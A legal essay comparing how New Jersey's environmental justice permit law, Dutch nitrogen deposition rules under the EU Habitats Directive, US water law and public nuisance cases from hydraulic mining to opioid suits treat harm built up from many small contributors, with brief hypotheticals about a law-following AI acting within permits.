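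Budgets also take years of measurement and modelling, and each covers one pollutant in one water body. They matter more after *San Francisco*, because a regulator that hasn't calculated how much each discharger may release can no longer issue a general order to keep the water clean instead.

The water act also lets states attach conditions to federal permits for projects that may pollute their waters, and the 2026 act narrows this power. Johansson reports that the change focuses state review on direct discharges, which could exclude effects across a whole watershed. Arnold & Porter think states can still address many of those effects, because state standards include the uses each state has designated for its waters.

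A law-following AI that drafts the agency's impact statement for the tenth gravel pit would refuse to hide the other nine if the agency's procedures required it to count them. If the agency lawfully chose to leave separate projects out, the AI would leave them out, and it would have no ground to refuse the work even if the river was close to its limit. The AI that runs the pit for the company has no duty under NEPA, which binds agencies. It would stop a discharge of muddy water that exceeded the level allowed by the company's permit, but it would keep pumping below that level even if its sensors showed that the trout were dying.

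## New Jersey's law on refusing permits in already polluted communities

A New Jersey statute of 2020 makes combined effects a reason to refuse a permit, whereas NEPA only requires agencies to study them. If a poor or minority neighbourhood already has more pollution and related problems than other places, the state must ordinarily refuse a permit for a new incinerator, scrapyard or similar facility that would add to them, even if it would meet every emission standard.

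Governor Phil Murphy signed the Environmental Justice Law on 18 September 2020. Mandarino (2020) reported for the news site Follow South Jersey that no other state had required permit refusals in already polluted communities. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection (NJDEP) wrote detailed rules, which took effect on 17 April 2023.

In its proposal for those rules, NJDEP (2022) explained that emission standards weren't enough because regulators often base them on how pollution affects general populations across wide areas. The standards may therefore not reflect what happens in one neighbourhood. Pollution from ten plants in one district can add up, as the effects of the ten gravel pits did, even if each plant stays within its limit.

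### Which neighbourhoods and which facilities

The law applies when a company needs a state environmental permit for a listed kind of facility in an "overburdened community". The community is a census block group, a small area that usually has between 600 and 3,000 residents. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S232* (2020), a block group is overburdened if it meets any one of these conditions:

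- at least 35% of households have incomes at or below twice the poverty threshold;
- at least 40% of residents identify as minority or as members of a tribe that the state recognises;
- in at least 40% of households, no adult speaks English "very well".

This definition does not include pollution. An unpolluted suburb where 40% of residents identify as minority qualifies, and the department considers pollution levels only at the next stage. According to Mandarino, about 310 municipalities, with a combined population of almost 4.5 million, contained at least one overburdened community in 2020.

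The statute covers major sources of air pollution (such as power plants), incinerators, landfills, scrapyards, sludge plants and most waste facilities. A recycling plant is covered only if it is meant to take in at least 100 tons a day, and a sewage plant only if its capacity is more than 50 million gallons a day. The statute exempts incinerators that hospitals and universities use for their own medical waste, and it doesn't cover warehouses, however many trucks they attract.

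The law also applies only if the company needs an individual permit under one of the state's laws on waste, water, air or land use. The statute exempts approvals for cleaning up contaminated land, and minor changes to a major air permit that don't increase emissions.

### Counting 26 stressors

The department measures a community's burden with 26 "stressors", which NJDEP's *Environmental Justice Law & Regulations* (2025) lists in eight categories. Many are direct measures of pollution, such as ozone, fine particles, sewer overflows and contaminated sites. Others are traffic, railways and the number of scrapyards. The list also includes a lack of trees or parks, possible exposure to lead paint, unemployment and low levels of education.

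*Section 7:1C-2.3* of the New Jersey Administrative Code sets out the counting method. For each stressor, the department calculates a state median and a county median, both excluding all overburdened communities. The lower median is the benchmark, and the stressor is "adverse" if the community's figure is higher.

The department then counts a community's adverse stressors and compares the total with the state or county median for that total, whichever is lower. A community above that median has "adverse cumulative stressors".

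Under *Section 7:1C-1.5* of the New Jersey Administrative Code, a facility has a "disproportionate impact" if it cannot avoid either pushing the community's count above the benchmark or, where the count is already above it, contributing to any adverse stressor. The definition sets no minimum size for that contribution.

Industry groups objected to much of this method. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, upheld the rules in *In the Matter of the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (2026), which includes the department's answers. One complaint was that the department would always be comparing cities with the countryside. The department replied that a county median alone would give too little protection in industrial counties, where the other communities are polluted too, and a state median alone too little in less industrial ones. The judges accepted this because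 the statute's only test is whether a community's burden is higher than that of other communities.

Another complaint was that unemployment and missing trees aren't pollution. The court answered that the statute also covers conditions that may harm public health. The department had argued that such conditions strain a community's resources and make later threats harder to manage. A lack of trees can raise the count and make a scrapyard easier to refuse, even though a scrapyard rarely affects how many trees a neighbourhood has.

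A stressor slightly above its benchmark adds as much to the count as one at five times its benchmark. The benchmarks are also low, which makes the test demanding for a new facility. About half of the less burdened block groups in the state exceed the state median for any given stressor. The department says it wants overburdened communities to be no worse off than others on any stressor, which would explain why it chose a median.

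### A scrapyard application

Suppose a company wants to open a scrapyard in an overburdened community. The scrapyard would meet every emission standard and bring 40 heavy trucks a day. The table gives invented figures for four of the 26 stressors and the count for all 26. Both medians exclude overburdened communities.

| Stressor | Community | State median | County median | Benchmark | Above it? |
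|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks a day | 900 | 300 | 500 | 300 | Yes |
| Fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | 8.4 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 | Yes |
| Scrapyards | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | No |
| Adverse stressors, out of 26 | 17 | 13 | 11 | 11 | Yes |

The community has 17 adverse stressors and the benchmark is 11, so it already has adverse cumulative stressors. The company must show that its yard would add to none of the 17. The yard would raise heavy traffic from 900 trucks a day to 940. The company might send the trucks by another route, but it could hardly avoid adding a fifth scrapyard. The scrap industry objected that the department counts a yard's existence as well as its effects, and the court replied that the statute itself lists scrapyards as a source of pollution. The department would therefore have to refuse the permit unless the yard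 qualified for an exception.

In another overburdened community with only nine adverse stressors, the same yard could add to all nine without having a disproportionate impact, unless it also pushed at least three more stressors above their benchmarks, bringing the count to 12. The law generally would not apply in a block group that isn't overburdened.

Before the department decides, the company must write an environmental justice impact statement covering both its own effects and the burden the community already bears. It must hold a public hearing in the community and send the statement to the department and the municipality at least 60 days beforehand. If the count is above the benchmark, or the yard would raise it above the benchmark, the company must also submit details of the site and its pollution controls. The company must answer all public comments in writing. The department must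 wait at least 45 days after the hearing before deciding.

In New Jersey, the department adds up the stressors before a company builds anything, so the applicant doesn't face San Francisco's problem with other people's pollution.

### Refusal for new facilities, conditions for old ones

The statute says that the department "shall" deny a permit for a new facility that fails the test. For the expansion of an existing facility or the renewal of a major air permit, it says only that the department "may" apply conditions. An earlier version of the bill would have required the department to deny expansions too, but legislators deleted that requirement before passing the bill.

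The department has said the law is intended to let lawful existing facilities continue to operate. Their owners have already spent money in reliance on a permit, whereas a new applicant can still build somewhere else. But a newcomer can be refused because of a burden that the existing facilities created. A modern plant with low emissions may be refused while an old, dirty one nearby keeps running, and the refusal doesn't reduce the existing burden.

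New Jersey therefore doesn't forbid the aggregate harm. A community may lawfully have 17 adverse stressors, and nobody has to bring the number down to 11. But because of that count, the department must refuse the next contributor's facility, even if it would otherwise be lawful. Whether the scrapyard gets a permit depends on what is already there, whereas Filburn's excess wheat broke a quota regardless of what his neighbours had sown that year. The European rule for protected habitats also counts an existing burden against a newcomer.

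Permit conditions can be demanding. An applicant must first propose every feasible measure to avoid adding to the stressors, then every feasible on-site measure to reduce what it can't avoid. If that isn't enough, it must propose measures elsewhere in the community, first to reduce the same stressors and then to reduce stressors to which it doesn't contribute. For example, a scrapyard that expands might have to pay for planting trees. The challengers argued that the statute allows conditions only on a facility's own construction and operation, which is the most natural reading of the words. The court relied on the law's wider purpose and upheld the off-site measures.

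### Compelling public interest

The department may still permit a new facility that fails the test if it serves a "compelling public interest" in the community. The facility must mainly serve an essential environmental, health or safety need of the community's residents, be necessary to meet that need, and have no reasonable alternative. The department's examples include water infrastructure, renewable energy and projects that reduce sewer overflows. The department may consider whether residents support or oppose the facility, and it can attach conditions to the permit.

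Jobs and tax revenue don't count in a facility's favor. The challengers thought this absurd, since unemployment is one of the 26 stressors. The department replied that promises of local jobs are hard to measure and enforce, and that the jobs may go to people from elsewhere. It added that a factory outside the community could employ residents without polluting the community. It also worried that developers would use general economic benefits as a pretext for putting more facilities in the same places. The court found the department's position reasonable.

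The challengers have a point that a new employer can improve a poor community's health by raising incomes. But nearly every facility employs somebody, so an exception for jobs would cover nearly every applicant, and the state would rarely have to refuse a permit.

### Two applications and a power plant

Only two applications had gone through the process by January 2026, according to a statement by the New Jersey Business & Industry Association in NJ Spotlight News' *Court upholds NJ's landmark environmental justice rules*. The association opposes the rules and blames them for a "chilling effect" on business. No outright refusal seems to have been reported.

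The law may still have an effect even if it produces few refusals, because a company that expects a refusal will probably withdraw its plans or choose another site. The low number of refusals could equally reflect slow procedures, or companies that have put off expanding until the litigation ends, and two applications are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The best-known dispute predates the rules and concerns a gas-fired backup power plant for the Passaic Valley sewage treatment plant in Newark. The operator proposed it after Superstorm Sandy cut the treatment plant's power in 2012, causing a spill of hundreds of millions of gallons of raw sewage. Inside Climate News' *The Fight Over New Jersey's Tough Environmental Justice Law* (2026) reports that the site is in the Ironbound, a district that already has three power plants, the state's largest waste incinerator and the remains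 of an Agent Orange factory.

The department reviewed the plan for four years under a 2021 interim order and approved it with 11 special conditions, including one that requires a compliance report every six months, according to the law firm Lowenstein's *Environmental Justice Is Here to Stay in New Jersey*. The operator had asked to modify an existing permit, so the statute would probably have allowed only conditions anyway. The Ironbound Community Corporation, a local group that had campaigned for the law, is challenging the permit in court. It and the city of Newark have also sued the operator for approving the project. By March 2026, two judges had stopped construction while the cases continued.

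The case is hard for the law's supporters because the sewage plant might flood streets with sewage again without backup power, and the operator says the generators would run only in emergencies. But residents already live near three power plants, each of which was presumably also built for a good reason.

### The challenge in the courts

Two groups appealed against the 2023 rules: the state chapter of the Institute of Scrap Recycling Industries, which represents more than fifty recycling businesses, and ELEC, an organisation of unionised construction engineers and their employers. They argued that the department had gone further than the statute allowed and that several rules were vague or arbitrary.

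On 5 January 2026, three judges of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, rejected every argument. New Jersey courts presume that an agency's rules are valid and defer to the agency, especially when it interprets a new statute that it administers. The judges also read the individual clauses in light of the legislature's aim of correcting a "historical injustice".

The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July 2026 to review the ruling and has not yet decided the case. The review covers four parts of the rules, which remain in force in the meantime (Antzoulis, 2026, *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules*).

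The first challenge is to the rules' reach into block groups without residents. A facility in an industrial zone where no one lives has to go through the process if the zone directly borders an overburdened community. The challengers argue that an area with no residents can't satisfy any of the three conditions in the statute. The department answers that smoke from across the street has much the same effect as smoke from inside the community. The statute's text seems to favor the challengers, although its purpose seems to favor the department.

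The Supreme Court will also decide which facilities count as new, which determines whether their owners face conditions or closure. The department treats a facility as new if it was operating without a required permit before the rules took effect. The scrap industry warns that a decades-old yard could face almost certain refusal because of an old gap in its paperwork. The department doesn't want businesses that avoided regulation to get the protection meant for those that complied.

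Another dispute is over air pollution controls. Certain new and expanding major sources must adopt the most effective technology available, regardless of cost, unless it is technically unworkable or has bad environmental or energy side effects. ELEC considers this a new pollution standard, which only the legislature could create.

The last part is the department's online map, which shows the 26 stressors for each community. The department issued it as guidance, without formal rulemaking. The Appellate Division agreed that it was optional, but in March 2026 the department announced that new applications must refer to the map's updated data. ELEC takes this as proof that the map is binding.

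ELEC has also asked the New Jersey Supreme Court to reconsider how much judges should defer to agencies. The US Supreme Court ended federal courts' duty to defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). If New Jersey follows, its courts would give much less weight to the department's readings of the statute.

The court's decision will probably change who must go through the process more than how the process works. According to Antzoulis, the rest of the rules, including the comparison with the median and the exclusion of economic benefits, will remain in place whatever the court decides. The duty to refuse is in the statute itself.

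New York completed a similar law in 2023, and Inside Climate News reports that some people expect it to be even tougher. The law bars the state from permitting a new project that would add more than a de minimis amount of pollution to a disadvantaged community's disproportionate burden. A project that would add very little pollution is therefore less likely to be refused in New York than in New Jersey, whose definition has no such threshold. New York may be stricter with existing polluters, because it can refuse some changes that would significantly increase the burden, while New Jersey can only attach conditions.

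Suppose the scrapyard company asks a law-following AI to build its yard in the community with 17 adverse stressors. The AI would describe the burden honestly in the impact statement and wait for the department's decision. If the department refused the permit, the AI would refuse to build, because building without a permit is unlawful. It would have no duty to refuse based on its own tally of the stressors. If the department granted the permit despite that tally, the AI would build the yard, and it would also build a warehouse next door that brought ten times as many trucks.

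## Dutch nitrogen permits and the farms that each add a little

The European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992 protects a network of nature reserves called Natura 2000. Like New Jersey's law, it can block a new project because of the harm others have already done to a place, but it also requires the state to keep the place from getting worse. In the Netherlands, where many cows, pigs and chickens are kept close to small reserves, these two rules have delayed permits for barns, roads and houses since 2019.

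Manure gives off ammonia, engines and furnaces emit nitrogen oxides, and both deposit nitrogen on the surrounding land. On a heath, the nitrogen acts as fertiliser, so grass outgrows the heather, and it also makes the soil more acidic. Ecologists give each type of habitat a critical load, the yearly deposition above which they can no longer rule out damage. Dutch law measures deposition in moles of nitrogen per hectare per year, and one mole weighs 14 grams.

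### Ruling out harm

Article 6 is part of the directive's chapter on the *Conservation of natural habitats and habitats of species*. Its second paragraph tells member states to take appropriate steps against the deterioration of protected sites. Article 6(3) deals with new plans and projects, in two steps:

- If a project is likely to affect a site significantly, "either individually or in combination with other plans or projects", somebody must assess what it would do to the site's conservation objectives.
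- The authority may then approve the project only if it has established that the project will not harm the site's integrity.

An exception in Article 6(4) allows harmful projects that serve an overriding public interest, if there is no alternative and the state compensates for the damage. A dyke might qualify, but an ordinary barn almost certainly wouldn't.

The leading case on Article 6(3), the Court of Justice of the EU's *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004), known as *Waddenzee*, was about boats that the Dutch government licensed each year to dredge for cockles in the Wadden Sea. The court held that each yearly licence could be a new project. It also set a low bar for requiring an assessment, which is needed unless objective information rules out a significant effect, alone or in combination with other plans or projects. Approval is much harder to get. According to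 the abstract on InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties and case law, an authority must refuse if any reasonable scientific doubt remains about the absence of harm.

Uncertainty about a total therefore works against the contributor, whereas in *Raich*, the cannabis case, it worked in favour of the legislature.

### The programme of 2015

Most nitrogen-sensitive Dutch reserves were already above their critical loads, so a strict reading of Article 6(3) would have stopped nearly every farm that wanted to expand. The government responded with the Programma Aanpak Stikstof (PAS), which began in July 2015 and assessed the expected growth of farms, roads and industry together. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, said the programme made room for activities that emit nitrogen and also contained measures to protect nature, according to the local news site Medemblik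 Actueel. These measures included cleaner barns, and mowing or stripping soil in the reserves. The government forecast how far deposition would fall and let new projects use part of that reduction before it happened.

What a farm had to do depended on how much it would add to the worst affected spot:

| Added deposition per hectare per year | Duty |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 mol (0.7 grams) | None |
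| More than 0.05 and up to 1 mol (14 grams) | Notify the authorities |
| More than 1 mol | Obtain a permit |

The programme did track the combined deposition from small contributors. It set aside an amount for them at each reserve, and once they had used 95% of it, the upper threshold there dropped from 1 mol to 0.05 mol. Its weakness was that the deposition it allowed depended on reductions that hadn't happened yet.

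Suppose a heath has a critical load of 1,000 mol but receives 1,400 (the figures are invented). The government expects its measures to cut this by 100 and lets new barns use 50 of that reduction straight away. If the measures work as expected, the heath ends up receiving 1,350, which is an improvement but still far above the critical load. If they achieve a cut of only 30, it ends up receiving 1,420.

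### The end of the programme

Two environmental groups, Mobilisation for the Environment and Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, challenged farm permits that relied on the programme, and in 2017 the Council of State put questions to the EU court. Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised that court in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2018). *Coöperatie Mobilisation for the Environment UA e.a* (2018), in a Dutch environmental law journal, summarises the argument against the programme: a fall in total nitrogen deposition doesn't justify extra deposition while a site still gets too much, and authorities may not count mere forecasts of future reductions.

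In *Coöperatie Mobilisation for the Environment* (7 November 2018), the Court of Justice of the EU was less categorical. A country may assess many small projects together and exempt those below a threshold from individual approval, but only if the joint assessment leaves no reasonable scientific doubt that the projects will not harm any of the sites. The assessment may count the benefit of a measure only if that benefit is certain when the assessment is made. The court added that where a site is already in poor condition, the possibility of allowing further projects is necessarily limited. Landmark Chambers' *CJEU gives judgment in habitats nitrogen deposition case* explains that deposition at the sites in question already exceeded the critical load. The court also held that grazing cattle and spreading manure may count as a "project".

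The PAS failed this test. In *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (2019), a ruling of 29 May on permits for six farms, the Raad van State (Council of State) held that authorities could no longer use the programme to approve anything. The programme had counted uncertain reductions, and some of its measures were needed anyway to stop the reserves deteriorating. The ruling also ended the thresholds, and Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beantwoording Statenvragen 3517 D66-GL-PvdD* (2019) told provincial politicians that the exemptions for notified activities and for grazing and manure were no longer valid. Within two weeks of the ruling, the agriculture ministry's *Voortgang Natura 2000* (Ministerie van LNV, 2019) warned parliament of immediate consequences for businesses, housing, roads and flood protection. In 2020 the government lowered the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 kilometres an hour, partly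 so that the resulting cut in nitrogen emissions could be used to permit new houses.

### Farms that had only notified

Several thousand farms and other businesses had notified the authorities, as the rules required, and had then built. After the ruling, it turned out that they had needed a permit all along and were operating without one. Permits that had already become final under the programme stayed valid, so a farm that added 3 mol and held a final permit was legally safer than a neighbour that added 0.6 mol and had never been allowed to apply for one.

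The government promised to legalise the notifiers, but a permit requires room for more nitrogen, and the nature reserves had none. Most notifiers were still waiting years later, and anyone with a sufficient interest could ask a province to enforce the law against them. In June 2026 the Directoraat Generaal Landelijk Gebied en Stikstof (2026), the part of the agriculture ministry that handles nitrogen, announced an emergency bill with a programme of measures meant to prevent both these enforcement requests and requests to withdraw existing permits.

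This is a drawback of deciding the question through a threshold that a court later struck down. The notifiers had not been careless. Requiring each of them to get a proper assessment in 2015 would have been slower, but they would have known their legal position.

### Offsetting on one farm

Some farmers tried to expand without emitting more nitrogen, for example by replacing an old shed with a larger, cleaner one. Dutch lawyers call this internal offsetting. From early 2021 a farmer could do this without a nature permit, because the comparison between old and new emissions showed no increase and so no significant effect.

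The Council of State abandoned that approach in two rulings on 18 December 2024. An authority deciding whether a permit is necessary must now assess the new project without subtracting the old one. The farmer can still count the offset at the next stage, as a measure that limits the damage, but has to show that nature doesn't need the same reduction to recover, which is hard on a heath that receives 1,400 mol and can bear 1,000. The rulings also apply to changes that farmers had made since 2020, although the court gave those farmers until 2030 to sort out their permits.

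The stricter approach has since spread to land-use plans. The Council had provisionally approved a calf farm's expansion, but in October 2026 it required the municipality to give better reasons for allowing it (Nieuwe Oogst's *Raad van State eist extra motivering voor forse uitbreiding kalverhouderij in Ede* (2026)). According to the Directoraat Generaal Landelijk Gebied en Stikstof, farms near a reserve can offset again if the province draws up a plan for that reserve and proves that nature there isn't deteriorating and will stay protected.

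### What the state itself owes

Stopping new barns keeps the total from rising, but it doesn't reduce the nitrogen falling on a heath that already receives 1,400 mol. Greenpeace therefore sued the state over the state's own duty to prevent deterioration. On 22 January 2025 a court in The Hague ordered the government to bring at least half of the nitrogen-sensitive nature below its critical load by the end of 2030, starting with the most vulnerable habitats, or pay €10 million. The state appealed, and the case was still pending in November 2026.

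Pascoe (2026), in *Dutch cabinet agrees plan to slash nitrogen pollution levels*, reports that the present cabinet's plan requires farmers to cut ammonia by 42–46% between 2019 and 2035, and that they had managed 18% so far. Farms in zones around the reserves would have to change their methods, keep fewer animals, move or close. If the voluntary measures fall short, a compulsory cut in livestock numbers would follow. The bill was presented on 3 November 2026. The cabinet has no majority in parliament and needs opposition votes, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Nitrogen law falls short for farmers but may help housebuilding*.

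The agriculture minister, Jaimi van Essen, is confident that the package satisfies the court. Greenpeace disagrees, and told the farming paper Nieuwe Oogst that it doesn't expect the plans to help the state on appeal (*‘Stikstofaanpak maakt hoger beroep tegen Greenpeace niet sterker’*, 2026). The dates support Greenpeace's view, since the court set a deadline of 2030 and the farm target is for 2035. The targets also measure different things, so a national cut in emissions may leave a particular heath well above its limit if the farms around it change least.

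A harder question is whether the state may take back permits it has already granted. The Council of State scheduled a hearing on this for 27 October 2026, in an appeal about Schiphol airport's nature permit. Wösten (2026), in *27 oktober 10 uur, rechtszitting Raad van State*, complains that the minister, contrary to a series of rulings since 2019, denies having to intervene in existing permits even as nature declines. Wösten is a lawyer who campaigns on the issue, and his claim that the government has granted far too many permits is partisan. But if a reserve is over its limit and nobody new may add anything, only existing contributors can bring the total down.

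### Too small to measure

Dutch officials calculate nitrogen deposition with a computer model and currently apply an extremely low de minimis threshold, ignoring anything below 0.005 mol (0.07 grams) per hectare per year. Gore-Langton reports that almost any building project that emits nitrogen needs a nature permit. German authorities generally disregard up to 300 grams from one project.

Farmers and builders find this absurd, and the government now agrees. In a letter of May 2025, Ministerie van LVVN's *Problematiek rondom stikstof en PFAS* (2025), the agriculture minister argued that the model's results for a single source are unreliable below a certain level, yet businesses are held responsible for them. Nobody can measure the extra gram on the heath. The permit system also blocks houses whose effect is trivial while large existing sources keep emitting.

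Opponents of a higher threshold answer that a site over its limit has no room for even a small addition. Suppose 1,000 barns each add 0.4 mol to the invented heath. Together they add 400 mol, the entire excess over its critical load, yet a threshold of 1 mol would exempt them all. The model's uncertainty about one barn does little to justify the exemption, because the barns' combined nitrogen still lands somewhere, even if the model is wrong about where. Under *Waddenzee*, doubt is also a reason to refuse a permit.

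A threshold could be harmless if it were low enough. If the 1,000 barns each stayed below 0.005 mol, they would add less than 5 mol between them. Whether a threshold is defensible therefore depends on both its size and how many contributors will use it, which can't be settled by studying the model's accuracy. In 2018 the EU court accepted thresholds in principle if the exempted projects are harmless together, which allows this kind of argument.

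The law still allows some building. In 2022 the Council of State struck down a general exemption for construction work in a case about Porthos, a project to store carbon dioxide under the North Sea. A year later it let Porthos go ahead, because an ecological study had ruled out harm from the project's small, temporary emissions. A large company can pay for such a study more easily than a farmer can. In August 2025 the Ministerie van LVVN published a draft decree that would exempt some sustainability projects with small, temporary emissions from the permit requirement.

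Successive governments have had trouble setting the threshold. In a 2025 debate, a member of parliament complained that the minister had suddenly announced a threshold of 1 mol, and that within days it turned out to need more time (Tweede Kamer (2025)). A 2026 motion called for at least 0.5 mol, on the grounds that national emission cuts would offset any small combined effects. The cabinet now aims to exempt small emitters starting on 1 July 2027, half a year earlier than planned (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil kleine stikstofuitstoot eerder vergunningvrij* (2026)). A firm below the threshold would no longer need a nature permit (EenVandaag's *Stikstofwet gepresenteerd* (2026)).

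On 20 November the cabinet set three conditions that the government must meet in time for the new threshold to go ahead (Nieuwe Oogst's *Kabinet stelt drie voorwaarden voor invoering rekenkundige ondergrens* (2026)). Earlier that month News Made Clear's *Dutch government targets July 2027 for nitrogen permit exemption* (2026), an AI-written article, reported that the minister hadn't yet named a figure. It also reported that he was working on a rule to stop a business from making one small increase after another, and that legal experts feared a court would strike the threshold down.

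Their fear seems reasonable, because the threshold would repeat the mistake of 2015 if it relied on emission cuts that are still to come. *Reflectie op 'Weer ruimte voor boer, natuur en bouw'* (2026), by the government's environmental planning agency, PBL, says the package could bring the farm target within reach, provided that drastic reforms succeed. That forecast is encouraging, but the EU court asked for certainty. A threshold would stand a better chance in court if the government first made the cuts and then showed that the exempted projects wouldn't use them up.

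Suppose a dairy farmer asks a law-following AI to enlarge one barn near the overloaded heath, and the deposition model predicts an extra 0.4 mol. The AI would refuse to start building without a permit, and if it were drafting the application, it couldn't honestly write that the heath had room. The total load affects whether this one barn is lawful, because the same barn beside a heath far below its critical load could probably go ahead. But if a valid threshold of 1 mol applied, the AI would build the barn, and the other 999 farmers' AIs would build theirs.

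## Public nuisance from mining debris to opioids

The wheat quota, New Jersey's permits and the Dutch nitrogen rules all depend on legislation. Public nuisance is mostly judge-made law, so a court can hold a contributor responsible for an aggregate harm even if no statute limits the total. In 1884, a federal judge used it to stop Californian gold mines from burying downstream farmland with debris. More recently, American states, counties and cities have used it against the companies that made, shipped and dispensed opioid painkillers, with much less consistent results.

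### What counts as a public nuisance

A person creates a public nuisance by interfering unreasonably with a right that belongs to the public as a whole, such as the use of a highway. This definition comes from section 821B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Restatements don't bind courts, but many state courts have adopted the definition. Under the same section, a court may find an interference unreasonable because:

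- it significantly affects public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience;
- a statute or regulation forbids the conduct; or
- the conduct continues or has lasting effects, and the defendant knows or should know that it significantly affects the public right.

A plaintiff in West Virginia must also prove that the defendant was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to justify liability, and that some remedy would abate the nuisance. *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (Keenan, 2025), a Fourth Circuit appeals court ruling, explains how judges in the state decide what is unreasonable. Breaking the law can be enough. If the defendant acted lawfully, the judge weighs the usefulness of the conduct against the gravity of the harm and how easily the defendant could have avoided it. A lawful act can therefore be a public nuisance, and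 the defendant may not know this until it loses in court.

Under Section 840E, a defendant is not excused merely because other people contributed to the same nuisance. The official comment on the section discusses people whose contributions are each small enough to be reasonable alone but together cause a substantial interference. One contributor's liability may then depend on whether he knows what the others are doing, since that knowledge can make his own contribution unreasonable. William Prosser's textbook on torts gives the example of a stream, where even slight pollution becomes unreasonable once similar pollution by others has brought the water close to the danger point. On this view, the tenth gravel pit could be a nuisance even though an identical first pit was not, unless a statute authorised the tenth pit's discharge.

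This is an attribution rule made for aggregate harms, and it makes the contributor's knowledge important, which it wasn't for Filburn.

### Gold mines on the Yuba River

Hydraulic miners in the Sierra Nevada washed away hillsides with jets of water to get at the gold. One eight-inch nozzle at the North Bloomfield mine released 185,000 cubic feet of water an hour. The miners let the gravel and sand run into streams that feed the Yuba River, which carried the debris down to the farms around Marysville.

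According to the Circuit Court, D. California's *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co. and Others*, mining debris had covered every riverside farm in a strip twelve miles long and two miles wide by the time the case was decided. The riverbed had risen above the surrounding land, and only levees protected Marysville. When one broke, floodwater several feet deep damaged a block of buildings owned by Edwards Woodruff, who had also lost 125 acres of farmland to the debris. The mines had washed out more than 100 million cubic yards of gravel, and an army engineer estimated that 700 million remained.

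In *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co. and Others*, Woodruff sued several mining companies together. They objected that each worked its own mine, without any common plan, and that he would have to sue them one at a time. Although California's Supreme Court had accepted this objection in a nearly identical case, Judge Lorenzo Sawyer rejected it in April 1883. He conceded that one mine alone might have no appreciable effect at Marysville. But the companies knew that the rivers would carry their debris to the same place, and that it would mix into a single mass on the way. In his view, they had in fact cooperated, even if they had not intended to.

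Sawyer relied on an English case about wagons blocking the way to an inn. The judge in that case gave the example of wheelbarrows left on a path. One might not inconvenience anybody, but a hundred could, and none of the hundred owners could defend himself by saying that his own did no damage.

In January 1884 Sawyer ruled against the companies and permanently forbade them to discharge debris into the river. He rejected their defences based on mining custom, their long use of the river and the laws that encouraged mining. He also refused to consider how much the order would inconvenience them. This was stricter than the approach of West Virginia's judges, who now weigh the harms and benefits of lawful conduct. Sawyer later fined the North Bloomfield company $1,500 for contempt after its tailings again entered a creek.

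Woodruff's case was much easier because he asked for an injunction rather than compensation. Sawyer could order all the companies to stop contributing to the debris without working out each one's share. Courts were more cautious about awarding damages. In a Nevada case that Sawyer cited, two landowners had independently let water run onto the same neighbour's land, and the state's supreme court allowed an injunction against both but refused to hold them jointly liable for damages. Under the modern Restatement, a court can divide damages if it has a reasonable basis for determining each cause's contribution. Schachtman Law quotes the Restatement's example of several sources polluting one stream. The opioid plaintiffs wanted billions of dollars, so each company's share mattered far more than it had on the Yuba.

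### Lawful sales and suspicious orders

In the 1990s, American doctors began to treat pain more aggressively and prescribe many more opioids. The drugs were legal and strictly regulated under the Controlled Substances Act, the same law that banned Diane Monson's cannabis plants. Under the Act, manufacturers sell to distributors, distributors ship to pharmacies, and pharmacies dispense to patients with prescriptions. Each company must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

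The public nuisance theory was that all these sales together had damaged the health of whole communities. In Cabell County, West Virginia, which includes most of Huntington, 1,002 people died of opioid-related overdoses between 2001 and 2018. The number of children in foster care doubled and hepatitis spread, with much of the harm reaching people who had never taken a pill.

Plaintiffs rarely relied on sales volume alone, because a judge could easily answer that patients needed medicine. They also alleged conduct that was wrongful in itself. They said that manufacturers had misled doctors about addiction and that pharmacies had filled prescriptions with obvious warning signs. They accused distributors mainly of ignoring suspicious orders.

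A federal regulation defines an order as suspicious if its size is unusual, if it departs substantially from the normal pattern, or if such orders come unusually often. The distributor must report a suspicious order to the DEA, then either refuse to ship it or investigate and ship only if it finds that the pills are unlikely to end up in illegal channels. The DEA can combine reports from many companies, so a distributor can do its part without knowing the total number of pills in a county.

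Distributors flagged orders by setting monthly limits for each pharmacy. AmerisourceBergen, now called Cencora, set each limit at three times the pharmacy's monthly average over the previous four months. A limit like this can rise with the purchases it is supposed to check. Suppose a pharmacy usually buys 10,000 pills a month, so its limit is 30,000. It could then buy 28,000 a month for four months without exceeding the limit, and if the company recalculated, the new limit would be 84,000.

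The companies also raised limits by hand. Keenan describes an email in which an AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that they were close to their limits, so that they could ask for higher ones and avoid reports to the DEA. Between 2007 and 2011 the company logged 775 orders above the limit from one Cabell County pharmacy and reported 16 of them as suspicious. The other 759 were not necessarily suspicious, since an order above a company's own limit can have an innocent explanation. Raising a limit did not explicitly violate any DEA regulation, but if a distributor did so to avoid flagging orders, it was defeating the purpose of the system it was required to run.

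### Oklahoma, San Francisco, Ohio and Baltimore

Most opioid suits never reached a verdict. Of the governments that went to trial, some won large awards and others lost. Courts later overturned or cut several of those awards.

| Place | Defendants | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Johnson & Johnson | $465 million, awarded in 2019 | State Supreme Court reversed in 2021 |
| San Francisco | Walgreens | About $230 million, settled in 2023 | Federal judge found Walgreens liable in 2022 |
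| Two Ohio counties | CVS, Walgreens, Walmart | $650.6 million, awarded in 2022 | State Supreme Court held in 2024 that a statute bars the claim |
| Baltimore | McKesson, Cencora | $266 million, awarded in 2024 | Judge cut the award to about $52 million in 2025 |

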